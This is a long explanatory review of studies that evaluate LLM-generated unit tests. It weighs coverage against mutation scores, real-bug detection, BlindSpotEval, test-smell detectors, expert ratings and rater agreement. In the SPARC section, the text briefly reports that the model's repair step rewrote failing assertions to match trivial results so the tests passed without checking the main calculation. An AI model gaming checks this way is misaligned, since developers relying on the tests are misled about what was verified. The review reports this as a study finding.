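Coverage seems to do even worse for Python suites that test whole classes. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* reports that mutation score had a correlation of r = 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage. This study also used mutants rather than real bugs.

Part of the reason is that coverage hardly varied, since median line coverage was 100% for every combination of prompt and model. A correlation measures whether suites with more of one thing have more of another, so it can't be calculated if all the suites have the same coverage. The two five-call `Parcel` suites, for instance, kill different numbers of mutants, but both have full coverage.

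Statisticians call this restriction of range, and a standard formula shows how large the effect can be. If the correlation over a full range of suites is r, and the spread of coverage (its standard deviation) shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

provided that the trend is a straight line and the scatter around it stays the same. With r = 0.6 and u = 0.2, r′ is about 0.15. So a moderate link between coverage and mutation score could shrink to something close to the observed 0.11 just because nearly all the suites were at the top of the scale. Mutation scores were bunched as well. Under the researchers' own prompt, the average for each model configuration was between 90% and 96%.

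The researchers also counted only the 2,099 of 4,000 suites that ran to completion. This was sensible. If they had given every failed suite a zero for both coverage and mutation score, the correlation would have been much higher, but only because a suite that doesn't run finds no bugs.

The 0.11 figure is good evidence that coverage cannot help a reviewer choose between the suites that current models write for classes like these, provided the suites run, because they all get nearly full coverage. It is weak evidence that coverage and fault finding are unrelated in general.

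None of the studies correlated bugs found with method coverage, the measure that reaches its maximum soonest. Doing so in the Defects4J experiment would have been pointless, because each suite targeted a single method and any suite that called it would have scored 100%.

The older results are also of limited use for judging generated tests, because many generated suites reach very high coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes note that their random suites rarely did, and that some earlier researchers had found a link between coverage and fault detection only at very high levels. If coverage does matter more at those levels, the 2014 figures would not show it, and the Python figures vary too little to reveal it.

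In the Python data, mutation score correlated negatively with the number of tests (−0.31) and with lines of test code (−0.39). Extra tests don't themselves lower the score, since adding a passing test can't reduce the number of mutants a suite kills. Models may write more tests for complicated classes, whose mutants are harder to kill.

### Similar coverage, different bugs

Two groups of tests can also have similar coverage but detect very different numbers of real bugs. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt et al., 2026) compared tests on 29 historical bugs from open-source Python projects. Tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while tests that developers had written for the same projects detected 5 (17.2%). The model's tests averaged 88.5% line coverage and 82.1% branch coverage, and the developers' tests averaged 84.8% and 75.2%. Neither difference in coverage was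 statistically significant.

The comparison was uneven because the model was given information about each bug, while the developers had written their tests before the bug came to light or without reference to it. The pipeline searched a folder of material about the bug, including the patch that fixed it and surrounding source code, and added up to three of these documents to the prompt. The model also had a description of the bug.

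One of the projects is the video downloader youtube-dl, where a function converts the times in subtitle files into seconds. The developers' test checks ordinary values such as "10", "3.5" and "7s", along with empty text and "abc". The model's test targets ".5s", a time that starts with a decimal point, and includes a comment that the buggy version will return nothing and fail. A developer who had read the same patch could have written that test.

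So the gap between 69% and 17.2% is not evidence that the model tests better than the developers. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as a reason to generate a regression test when someone fixes a bug. A fair comparison would give human testers the same documents. In a small part of the study, a researcher wrote tests for eight functions with the same information as the model, but the detection figures cover only the 29 historical bugs.

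The gap between coverage and detection remains, whoever wrote the tests. When the model knew about the bug, it knew which input to try and which result to expect, and it needed hardly any additional coverage to use that knowledge. However, the coverage figures are averages over all 52 tasks in the study, including 23 that are not among the historical bugs. On the 29 bugs alone, coverage with and without that knowledge may have differed more than the averages suggest.

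### Qualities that a bug count leaves out

These experiments are relevant to one of the three explanations for the puzzle, that coverage is a poor measure of how well tests find faults. Coverage usually is a poor measure for a single test suite, especially when the code may already be wrong. But no engineer rated the tests in these experiments, and none of the experiments measured structure or maintainability as a reviewer would understand them.

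In the class-level Python study, the researchers calculated the cyclomatic complexity of each test, which is the number of independent paths through its code. The mean was 1.09 for human-written tests, so nearly all of them had only one path, and between 2.2 and 3.0 for the models' tests. The researchers mention test smells as a known problem but did not count them. In the 29-bug study, the model's tests averaged 31 lines and the developers' tests 9.6. About two thirds of the model's tests had a written description, while none of the developers' did. Vathana and colleagues infer from the length that the human tests are easier to maintain, which is plausible, but they did not ask anyone to maintain either kind.

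Even real-bug detection, the best measure in these studies, leaves out most of what a reviewer reads. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a suite had about twelve tests on average and got full credit for a bug if any one of them caught it. The other tests could be near-copies of one another, have misleading names or assert something false without changing the result, but a developer who adopted the suite would have to read and maintain them all.

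## What inspection of the test code shows

Researchers can't tell from a count of detected bugs why a test suite missed the others, so they check the test files item by item. They check whether any test passes an empty list, whether an assertion would fail if a price were wrong, and whether several tests repeat the same set-up. Engineers look for the same things in a review, but these questions have definite answers, so a program can answer many of them and nobody has to give an overall mark.

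### Scoring inputs, branches and assertions separately

Shi and colleagues, whose generated tests included the placeholders and wrong expected values described earlier, scored those tests with their own method, BlindSpotEval. The tests are for Java functions in ObligBench, which the researchers collected from public code. It has 895 complex functions, all in the top 5% of their sample for branching or nesting, and 700 simple ones. The median length is 35 lines for the complex functions and three for the simple ones.

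GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder 30B each wrote tests for all 895 complex functions in four ways: answering a plain request, planning the cases before writing code, planning and then revising once after seeing which mutants had survived, and working inside Panta, which points the model to paths its tests have not reached. This produced 14,320 test files (895 × 4 × 4). A "test" in this study is a whole file for one function.

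About one file in five (19.7%) failed to execute, with 10.0% not compiling and 9.7% crashing, timing out or stopping at an assertion that did not match the code. Shi and colleagues also removed the placeholders and a few files they could not classify, then scored the remaining 72.1%. Qwen3-Coder lost 65% of its files, while the other three models together lost 15%. Planning first had the lowest failure rate of the four approaches, 21.5%, compared with 32.7% for a plain request.

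BlindSpotEval has three scores, which follow the usual order of a test: prepare the input, call the code, check the result.

To check boundary values, a program reads each function and lists inputs that a thorough tester might try. For a number, it lists zero and a negative value; for a text or a list, null and an empty one; and for a true/false parameter, both values. If the code compares a parameter with a fixed number, the program also lists that number, a value below it and a value above it. A parameter's score is the share of its listed values that the tests use. The function's score is the average over its parameters, and assertions don't affect it.

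To score control flow, the program plants mutants in every construct that decides which code runs. It forces each condition to be always true and then always false, and it deletes each statement that raises an error. It also empties each `catch` block, which handles errors, each `case` block, and each `default` block, which handles values that no `case` lists. A condition scores half a point for each of its two mutants that the tests kill, and any other construct scores one point or zero. The control-flow score is the average. A mutant counts as killed only if an assertion fails, not if the tests merely crash.

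To measure assertion strength, the program changes what a function returns, for example by adding 1 to a number or emptying a list, or changes the type of error it raises. The score is the share of these changes that an assertion catches, counting only code that the tests reached.

The `fee` method of `Parcel` shows how the scores differ. Its `weight` parameter has eight entries on the list: zero, a negative number, and a value below, at and above each of the limits 0 and 10. The call `fee(3, False)` covers two of the eight (above 0 and below 10) and one of the two for `express`, so its boundary score is (2/8 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.38. The larger suites in the table add `fee(12, True)` and a test that expects an error from `fee(0, False)`.

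| Tests of `fee` | Branch coverage | Boundary values | Control flow | Assertion strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, result only "not null" | 3/6 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| One call, exact value | 3/6 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Three calls, prices only "not null" | 6/6 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Three calls, exact values | 6/6 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1 |

The last suite has full branch coverage, but its boundary score is below 1 because it doesn't test a negative weight or a weight of exactly 10. The suite with a single call, checked against an exact value, has a perfect assertion score because the call never reaches the line that raises the error, so that line is left out of the calculation. The assertion score means little without the branch coverage and boundary scores.

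### What the models left out

The models tried each value of a true/false parameter in about 93% of the cases that called for it, but they tried null in only 34.8%, an empty text or list in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. Null, empty and negative values make up three quarters of the inputs on the lists. Shi and colleagues suggest that models readily use values that appear in the code and miss those that a tester has to think of.

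Branch coverage can hide a missing null test. For example, an empty string makes the condition `obj == null || obj.isEmpty()` true and a non-empty string makes it false, so tests using only those two inputs cover both branches without passing null.

With a plain request, GPT-5.4 tried null in 33% of cases. When instructed to plan and then revise its tests, it tried null in 69% of cases and negative numbers in 62%. All these figures may be somewhat low, because BlindSpotEval could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the calls.

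The control-flow scores were lowest for `catch` blocks (0.100) and `default` blocks (0.312). To run a `catch` block, a test has to trigger an error, for instance by making a mocked database connection fail. The score does not distinguish tests that never triggered an error from tests that triggered one but checked nothing afterwards. An ordinary line-coverage report would reveal the first kind, so part of this finding does not require a new measure.

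Conditions in `if` statements scored 0.448, partly because of the scoring rule. When the first condition in `fee` is always true, every valid parcel raises an error and the tests crash, which earns no credit. Even the best suite in the table can therefore get only half a point for that condition. The same limit applies to any condition that guards against bad input by raising an error, unless a test asserts that no error occurs.

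Shi and colleagues also compared their mutants with PIT's. With the settings they used, PIT made a mutant for only 1.4% of the statements that raise errors, so an ordinary mutation score would leave most of them out. They report that PIT scored the tests at 0.927 on `if` statements and conclude that PIT overstates how well the tests check them. This comparison is less convincing because, for every kind of construct with a PIT score, the score is within one percentage point of the share of those constructs that PIT could mutate. This suggests that the score partly reflects what PIT can mutate.

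Assertions were the strong point, catching on average 84% of changes to returned values, from 71% for collections to 90% for true/false results. Assertions as weak as `is not None` on a price are therefore not typical of these models. Assertions were much weaker at checking the contents of objects. They usually caught the replacement of a whole object with null, but when the program replaced an object's contents with default values, they caught the change in 53 of 163 cases (32.5%). They caught only 62.5% of changes to the type of error, partly because some tests accept any error.

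Like mutation scores, these figures are based on the assumption that the current code is correct, so they do not contradict the very low detection rates that Hamidi and colleagues found when the code was faulty.

GPT-5.4 and Gemma also wrote tests for the 700 simple functions, as a check on whether complexity causes these gaps. Negative numbers and empty inputs were again among the values they tried least, so complicated code is not the only reason that models omit them. The comparison can't settle much else, including whether models also neglect error handling in simple code, because the simple functions have no `catch` blocks, only 74 parameters that could be null, and only 13 methods with an error type to check.

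### Test smells

BlindSpotEval covers correctness but not structure or maintainability. The usual automatic check for these is to search for test smells, which are recurring patterns that researchers think make test code hard to understand or maintain. Two of the most common are assertion roulette and magic numbers.

```
def test_fee():
    parcel = Parcel()
    assert parcel.fee(3, False) == 5
    assert parcel.fee(12, True) == 18
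    assert parcel.fee(10, True) == 10
```

This test has assertion roulette, meaning several assertions without explanatory messages. A developer who learns only that `test_fee` failed has to work out which of the three prices is wrong. The first failure also ends the test, so the remaining prices go unchecked. The remedy is to add a message to each assertion or write three tests. The problem is smaller than it used to be, because current test frameworks usually print the failing line and its values.

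A magic number is an unexplained number in a test. *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation* (Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java test that passes 15.5 to a method and expects the results 15 and 30. A reader has to work out that 15.5 is a time in hours and that the test expects half past three in the afternoon. Named values would make this obvious.

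Replacing a magic number with a named constant doesn't always improve a test. In `fee(3, False) == 5`, naming the 5 `LIGHT_PARCEL_PRICE` adds little. If the test imported that name from the program, it would also stop catching a wrong price, since the expected value would change along with the code. Replacing `is not None` with `== 5` makes the test much stronger, even though it adds a magic number.

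Ouédraogo and colleagues measured how common smells are in Java tests generated for whole classes. They ran their experiments from November 2023 to April 2024 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which are now old models. They used tsDetect, a program that looks for about 20 smells, and counted a suite as having a smell if it contained at least one instance. The table gives the percentages for GPT-3.5 on classes from Defects4J.

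| Prompt | Assertion roulette | Magic number | Empty test | Test without assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57 | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| With an example | 73 | 100 | 13 | 15 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 | 99 | 34 | 42 |
| Several lines of reasoning | 70 | 100 | 5 | 6 |
| Three imagined testers who refine the tests together | 30 | 100 | 52 | 55 |

A warning that applies to nearly every suite, as the one for magic numbers does, cannot help anyone choose between them.

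Assertion roulette varies between prompts, and Ouédraogo and colleagues credit the step-by-step reasoning and imagined-tester prompts with the cleanest tests. But these two prompts also produced by far the most empty tests and tests without assertions. A test without assertions cannot have assertion roulette, so much of the apparent improvement may come from tests that check nothing.

The same study comes close to the original puzzle because it measured both method coverage and readability. Ouédraogo and colleagues scored readability with a program that earlier researchers had validated against human judgements. They compared the models with EvoSuite, an older tool that builds Java tests by trying sequences of calls and keeping those that raise coverage. Its suites averaged 99% method coverage but only 51 out of 100 for readability, while GPT-3.5, given a plain request, averaged 57% method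 coverage and 78 for readability. Empty tests may have distorted the readability scores too, since GPT-3.5 got its highest average, 85, with the three imagined testers.

### How far to trust a smell detector

Detectors apply fixed rules to the text of a test. *Test Smell Detection Tools* (2021), a survey of detectors, found that several look for the same smells but may implement the rules differently, so a study's results can depend on which tool it uses. It also calls for a shared set of labelled examples for checking the tools. Pontillo, Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning-based test smell detection*, note that existing detectors have limited accuracy and depend on adjustable thresholds. Ouédraogo and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has high rates of false alarms and missed cases, and they checked some of the tests by hand.

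Developers often disregard the warnings. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) cites research in which developers found them unrepresentative and responded better to judgements that a person had verified. *Characterizing High-Quality Test Methods* (Veloso and Hora, 2022) cites a study in which developers never fixed 90% of test smells. That figure alone doesn't prove the warnings were wrong, since developers may agree with a warning but lack time to act on it. But the same paper also cites evidence that practitioners don't regard smells as real problems.

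Their own experiment helps separate useful warnings from harmless ones. They calculated a mutation score for each of the 18,321 test methods in five open-source Java projects and compared the 100 best with the 100 worst. The study predates the spread of coding agents, so people wrote most or all of these tests. Magic numbers and assertion roulette were more common among the best methods. The best methods averaged 3.7 assertions without messages and the worst averaged 1.6. Extra assertions tend to catch more faults, but they also trigger the assertion roulette warning.

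Other smells did point to weak tests. Tests that pause for a fixed time appeared only among the worst 100 methods. Those methods also contained 76% of the general fixtures (set-up code that creates more than the individual tests use) and 68% of the tests without assertions. The comparison covers two extremes and measures only fault detection. A magic number could make a test slower to understand without making it worse at finding bugs, and this experiment would not show that.

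### Problems that readers found

The smell lists leave out many problems that a person notices. For *A manual categorization of new quality issues on automatically-generated tests* (Galindo-Gutierrez, Narea and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers independently read 2,340 tests that EvoSuite had written for 100 Java classes and noted every problem that no known smell covered. After several rounds of discussion, the team identified 13 issues in four groups.

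In the first group, the assertions don't match the calls. One test calls a method that compares two objects, ignores the result and then asserts an unrelated number that was fixed when the object was created. The comparison method counts as covered although the test never checks its result. In 10.3% of the tests, a call returned a value that the test never used, and 14.0% called a method that changes an object but didn't check the change. In most of the latter cases, the class had no public method that would let a test observe the change, so fixing them may require redesigning the code under test.

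The second group is redundancy. In 23.5% of the tests, the assertions checked an object's starting values when other tests had already done so, and 21.2% repeated at least two lines of set-up from another test in the suite. The third group is set-up that fails, and the fourth is tests that only read back a stored field or confirm a constant.

Galindo-Gutierrez and colleagues judge tests with failed set-up differently from BlindSpotEval. In 12.8% of all the tests, the code crashed because the test had passed null to it, and the test recorded the crash as expected behaviour. Galindo-Gutierrez and colleagues consider such tests of little use if the class assumes that nobody will pass null, because the result is predictable. BlindSpotEval gives credit for the same input. Either view can be right, depending on whether the method promises to handle null. The parameter's type doesn't show whether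 it does, and often the code doesn't either.

These percentages may not apply to language models. EvoSuite selects calls for the coverage they add and has no description of what a class is for, so it clearly risks mismatching calls and assertions. In BlindSpotEval, models did better on simple return values, but their weak results on the contents of objects suggest they sometimes have a similar problem.

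### Which judgements a program can make

Shi and colleagues tested whether their program could replace a human reader in judging whether a test had used a particular boundary value. Two of them independently labelled 780 cases, and their agreement with the program was 0.985 and 0.972 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program can be this reliable when the answer is in the text of the test, but it is much less reliable when the answer depends on what the code is supposed to do or how a person will understand the test.

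| Reviewer's question | What a program can check | What still needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs well chosen? | Whether tests use null, empty, negative and limit values | Whether the function has to handle them |
| Would a wrong result make the test fail? | Whether an assertion fails when the result changes | Whether the expected result was right to begin with |
| Does the test check what it calls? | Whether any assertion uses the returned value | Whether the test's name promises the same thing |
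| Is the test easy to follow? | Its length, unexplained numbers, assertions without messages | Whether the case makes sense to a colleague |
| Is the set-up tidy? | Repeated lines | Whether sharing them would make the tests clearer |

The first three questions concern correctness, and programs can answer a large part of each. They are still limited by the lack of a specification. If a team wrote down which inputs a function accepts and what it should return for them, more of the right-hand column could be automated. For example, a written rule that `fee` must reject negative weights would settle whether tests without a negative weight have a gap.

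Structure and maintainability have been harder to assess automatically. Programs can count repeated lines and unexplained numbers, but the same pattern can be harmless in one test and confusing in another. A test with three assertions may check three unrelated behaviours or three parts of one result. Tools that detect assertion roulette give the same warning in both cases, but only the first goes against Google's advice to write one test per behaviour.

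Reading test code can also reveal correctness defects that automatic checks miss. In Leith's study, AI agents used seven questions to review individual tests and flagged 19 for weak assertions. Manual analysis confirmed a defect in all 19, although 14 had looked sound in an automatic check that undid the original code change to see whether the test would fail.

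## What experts find when they rate generated tests

A second reader can confirm or reject a claim that an assertion is weak. Expert ratings are harder to check because the reviewer also has to score the quality of a whole suite. The most direct evidence on whether coverage agrees with expert ratings would come from measuring the method coverage of a group of suites and having experts score the same suites.

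Few studies both report method coverage and recruit people to rate the tests. Benchmarks that report method coverage are mostly designed to run without people. Lops, Narducci and colleagues (2025) present one in *LLMs for Automated Unit Test Generation and Assessment in Java*. Their benchmark, AgoneTest, calculates line, branch and method coverage, mutation scores and 18 test smells. They list two others that report method coverage, TestBench and ProjectTest, which both use only automatic measures. They also describe an earlier tool's need for human evaluation as a drawback. Researchers who recruit raters usually report line and branch coverage.

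### Near-complete method coverage and the lowest rating

Boorlagadda and Atluri (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Test-Skeleton Generation*, come closest to the puzzle. They asked four models for test skeletons of a Ruby class with 28 methods, which students had written for a university course. A test skeleton is an outline that names what to test and leaves the tests for later. In RSpec, a Ruby test framework, the skeleton for the `fee` method of `Parcel` would be an empty block with a label:

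```
describe '#fee' do
end
```

Boorlagadda and Atluri calculated method coverage as the share of methods that had a block. One co-author, an RSpec expert, then scored each skeleton from 1 to 5 on six dimensions without knowing which model had written it.

| Model | Methods with a block | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Best practices | Scalability | Maintainability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
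| DeepSeek-Chat | 28/28 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28/28 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28/28 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4 | 27/28 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |

GPT-4's tests covered 96% of the methods but got the lowest average rating. The reviewer's main complaint was that GPT-4 labelled a class method `#self.copy_assignment_to_course`, when by convention `#` marks a method called on an object and `.` marks one called on the class itself. The reviewer also found that the blocks were in no sensible order. The mislabelled method still counted as covered, because the only method GPT-4 missed was an alias, a second name for an existing method.

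Boorlagadda and Atluri warn that the wrong label could lead to skipped tests. That seems unlikely, because RSpec treats the label as a description and runs whatever is in the block, but the wrong label would still mislead a reader.

No tests ran in this experiment, so an ordinary coverage tool would have reported 0% for all four skeletons. GPT-4's skeleton had both the lowest coverage and the lowest average expert rating, but a coverage gap of one method means little because DeepSeek-Chat also dropped to 96% on some runs. Comparing the other three skeletons is more informative, since all had full coverage but their average ratings ranged from 3.0 to 4.2.

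The prompt affected the scores too. The researchers requested one empty block per method and prohibited test cases and comments, yet the reviewer marked skeletons down on completeness for lacking groups of related cases and set-up code. Gemma 2 9B at first wrote prose about unrelated topics, so the researchers had to give it an example of the expected output.

The experiment is one example of the puzzle, and it uses an unusual definition of method coverage. It can't show how common the puzzle is because it rests on one person's view of four outlines for one class.

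### Where coverage and ratings agree

Experts and coverage can also favour the same tests. Chowdhury, Fu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *SPARC*, tested a pipeline that writes tests for programs in C, a language with functions instead of methods. Their pipeline lists the paths through each function and asks a model, DeepSeek V3.2, for a test of each path. It then compiles and runs the tests, tries up to three times to repair those that fail, and discards the rest. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model a plain request for tests of every path, with no repairs. These are the averages over 59 programs:

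| Measure | SPARC | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Function coverage | 94.9% | 68.9% |
| Line coverage | 89.4% | 58.0% |
| Branch coverage | 81.9% | 55.8% |
| Mutation score | 58.3% | 37.5% |

Five graduate students and five software engineers with at most five years' experience rated the tests. For each task, they saw a C function with one test from each source, in random order and without tool names, and scored both tests from 1 to 5. Across 150 such comparisons, SPARC's tests scored higher by 1.01 points on readability, 1.02 on correctness, 1.17 on completeness and 0.88 on maintainability.

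Here, the suites with near-complete function coverage also got clearly better ratings, probably because the two sources differed so much in quality. For one program, the tests from the plain request covered only 10% of the functions, and a generator that fails so badly will probably do worse on most measures. Coverage is much less useful when all the suites are close to 100%, as in the experiment with the Ruby class.

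Even in this study, full function coverage was not enough for a good test. KLEE had the highest average coverage, at 98.1%, but the raters had no tests from it to judge. It works out which inputs would send a program down each path and outputs only those inputs, without assertions or set-up code.

SPARC reached 84% of the functions in the tulipindicators library but killed only 13% of the mutants. The model often generated trivial inputs, such as an empty array, that made a function return at once. When the assertion failed, the repair step changed it to match the trivial result, and the test passed without running the main calculation. The published ratings are averages over all tasks, so they don't show whether the raters marked such tests down.

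An older experiment compared generated tests with human ones. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *No More Manual Tests?*, asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, for a test of each of 1,000 Java methods. Only 42.1% of the tests compiled and 24.8% passed. Five developers with four or five years of Java experience then rated the 248 passing tests, along with the tests that the projects' own developers had written for the same methods. They did not know which were which. They used this rubric:

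| Criterion | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Most are easy to understand | Some are easy to understand | Most are hard to understand without much context |
| Layout | Good structure, clear logic | Reasonable, with minor issues | Chaotic or very repetitive |
| Assertions | Accurate | Reasonable but weak | Wrong |
| Effort to adopt | None | Simple changes | Extensive changes |

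The generated tests were comparable to the human-written ones in readability (the first two criteria), usability (the last two), and coverage. The rubric and the selection of tests explain much of this result, which may seem surprising for a 2023 model given the weak assertions in earlier examples.

On this rubric, a `Parcel` test that checks `fee(3, False) is not None` would get 2 points for its assertion, one that checks for 5 would get 3, and one that checks for 6 would get 1. The rubric therefore gives different scores to tests with identical coverage. But it has no criterion for missing cases, so a single good test of a light parcel could get full marks even if no test included an express delivery.

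Yuan and colleagues excluded the three quarters of tests that did not pass, which was reasonable because no developer would adopt them as they were. Their raters therefore judged the model's successes rather than its typical output. Coverage has the same problem if researchers calculate it only for suites that run. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* reports a 2026 experiment in which the DeepSeek configurations averaged close to 100% line coverage on the suites that ran, but the suites for 75% to 93% of the classes did not run.

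### Satisfied readers and surviving mutants

A reviewer can approve of tests that miss most planted faults. In *Combining TSL and LLM to Automate REST API Testing* (Barradas, Paes and Neves, 2025), eight models wrote tests for six web services, working only from a description of each service's interface. The first author read all the tests, roughly 1,600 by the averages in the paper, and found all of them satisfactory in readability, clarity and agreement with the described rules. The models' average branch coverage ranged from 59.3% to 71.7%, and their average mutation score, the share of planted faults the tests detected, ranged from 22.6% to 40.8%.

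Gemini 1.5 Pro had the second-highest branch coverage, 70.0%, and the lowest mutation score. The reviewer gave its tests the same verdict as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest mutation score.

One of the published examples shows how a reader might approve a weak test. The test creates a user, logs in with that user's password and checks the response. It has a descriptive name and clearly separates set-up, call and assertion. But it checks only the status code and that the user ID and two access tokens are not empty, so it would pass even if the service returned another user's ID.

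Barradas and colleagues suggest that the mutation scores were low because the models never saw the code. The interface description may omit some of the services' behaviour, and tests written from it would not check that behaviour. About a third of the branches also never ran, so any mutants there survived. The reviewer compared the tests with the description, while mutation testing compared them with the code, so both results can be correct. But the review is weak evidence of quality, because the reviewer had also designed the method, knew where the tests came from and used no numerical scale.

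Raters can also give low marks to tests that run perfectly. In a small student project, *Evaluation of AI-Driven Software Testing Methods Applied to a Microservice*, Schlötermann and Crea rated tests of a single service from 1 to 5, considering assertions and how much the tests covered. They had also planned to measure code coverage and mutation scores, but they dropped coverage because several tools wrote too few tests, and mutation scores because the mutation tools were unstable.

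| Tool | Tests | Share that passed | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pynguin | Unit | 100% | 1/5 | Duplicates, few edge cases, generic names |
| KushoAI | Interface | 100% | 2/5 | More than 900 tests with generic assertions |
| GitHub Copilot | Unit | 96% | 3/5 | Mostly happy paths |
| ChatGPT | Unit | 0% until someone fixed the imports | 4/5 | Detailed assertions, better edge cases |

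The highest-rated tests could not run, while the lowest-rated tests all passed. Pynguin predates language models and generates tests by searching for calls that raise coverage. Mouman (2025) notes in *PyTestGuard* that it can achieve high coverage, but nobody measured its coverage here. Only two students rated the tests, and they ran each tool once, so the scores are weak evidence. The reasons behind the scores are more useful because anyone can check, for example, whether a file contains duplicates.

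### What the reasons have in common

Some complaints are about things that a coverage report cannot show. In *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026), ten Java developers rated 400 tests, one from each of four tools for 100 methods, without knowing which tool had produced each test. They used the four criteria from Yuan and colleagues. ChatUniTest got the best layout scores, mainly because its tests were concise, while HITS lost points for unnecessary imports and unclear structure. All 400 tests could run because the researchers chose only methods for which all four tools had produced a working test.

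The preference for concise tests somewhat supports Vathana and colleagues' inference that the developers' shorter tests are easier to maintain than the model's, but it is still a preference for how the code looks. None of these raters had to change a test after the code under test changed, so their maintainability scores are predictions.

Missing edge cases are another frequent complaint. A coverage report reveals only some of them, as it did for `Parcel`, and automatic measures that compare text have a similar weakness. *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) studies test cases that describe in ordinary language what a tester should do and see. The researchers compared generated cases with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Because a generated set can score well and still lack an important edge case, they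 also asked people to rate the test cases for 52 functions of various systems. Human-written cases scored highest for correctness, at 4.31 out of 5. Scores for how easily the cases could be turned into test code were much closer, at 4.43 for the human cases, 4.33 for GPT-4o's and 4.30 for Llama 3.1's.

*LLMCFG-TGen* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that ratings depend on the dimension being rated. It also studies written test cases, not code. In one example, a library member selects items to borrow, clicks "Cancel" and confirms, after which the system should record nothing. The paper compares prompting a model directly with using two pipelines, AGORA and its own LLMCFG-TGen. LLMCFG-TGen first has the model draw up a graph of the possible courses of events, then write a test case for each path.

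Six practitioners with 8 to 19 years' experience rated 351 test cases on a five-point scale. They were a senior test engineer and a quality assurance manager from each of three companies. To compare two sources of test cases, Yang and colleagues calculated the probability that a random score for the first is higher than a random score for the second, counting ties as half. A value above 0.5 favours the first source, and 0.5 means no difference. On this measure, LLMCFG-TGen scored 0.82 against the direct request for completeness, 0.73 for faithfulness to the requirements, 0.59 for correctness and 0.36 for clarity.

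The practitioners rated the pipeline's test cases as more complete but less clear than those from the direct request. An automatic comparison also favoured the pipeline on completeness. With GPT-5.4 as the generator, LLMCFG-TGen's test cases covered 91% of the paths in the requirements, compared with 78% for the direct request. Using path coverage to predict the ratings would have given the right order for completeness but the wrong order for clarity. Averaging the ratings across the four dimensions would have hidden this contrast between completeness and clarity.

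### How closely raters agree

Several raters are useful only if researchers check how far they agree. One common statistic, Kendall's coefficient of concordance (W), measures whether raters put the same items in the same order. Suppose three raters rank four test suites from best (1) to worst (4):

| | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C | Suite D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
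| Rater 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of ranks | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 |

If the raters agreed completely, the sums would be 3, 6, 9 and 12. If their rankings cancelled out, every sum would be 7.5, the average. W measures how far the sums are spread out, as a share of the largest spread possible:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of suites and S is the sum of the squared differences between each rank sum and the average. Here S is 3.5² + 2.5² + 2.5² + 3.5² = 37, so W = (12 × 37) / (9 × 60) = 0.82. The raters agree that A and B are better than C and D and disagree only about the order within each pair.

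Kendall's W is 1 when raters rank the suites identically and 0 when every suite has the same rank total. Random rankings by m raters give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three raters. A W of 0.3 from three people is therefore no better than guessing, while the same figure from thirty would show a modest but real tendency to agree. W also ignores how strict the raters are. If one rater scores four suites 5, 4, 3 and 2 and another scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, their W is 1, even though the second would fail suites that the first would accept.

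In the study by Yang and colleagues, agreement among practitioners (W) was 0.04 for correctness, 0.11 for clarity, 0.12 for faithfulness and 0.23 for completeness, which they describe as low to moderate. They had already run a pilot study, discussed the sources of disagreement and refined the guidelines.

The paper describes W as agreement among practitioners across use cases, which leaves unclear what was ranked. If all six practitioners ranked the same long list of items, chance would produce a W of about 0.17, and three of the four dimensions fall below that. If each practitioner's ranking of the three sources was counted separately for each of the 30 use cases, there would be 180 rankings, and chance would produce a W below 0.01. The second reading seems more likely, because W is highest on the dimensions where the sources differed most. On either reading, the average correlation between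 two rankings was at most about 0.23.

Raters agree no better on code. Chowdhury and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They calculated alpha from how strongly each rater preferred one test to the other on each task. It was 0.32 for readability and between 0.08 and 0.23 for the other three dimensions.

SPARC can lead by about a point on average even though the raters agree so little. Suppose every rater prefers SPARC by roughly one point, but the gap varies randomly between zero and two points from task to task. The average lead is then real and easy to detect, but the raters don't agree about which tasks have the largest lead, so alpha is close to 0. Raters can therefore agree on which of two tools is better on average even when one rater's score for a test poorly predicts another's. Restriction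 of range has a similar effect on the correlation between coverage and bug finding.

Chowdhury and colleagues treat the 150 comparisons as independent in their statistical tests, but the comparisons come from only ten people, each of whom may consistently like a certain style. The preference for SPARC is probably real, given its size, but less certain than the reported significance implies.

People agree much more closely on specific questions than on broad ones. The two researchers who checked BlindSpotEval agreed closely on boundary values, for example, but a rating of a test's maintainability from 1 to 5 depends partly on who will maintain it.

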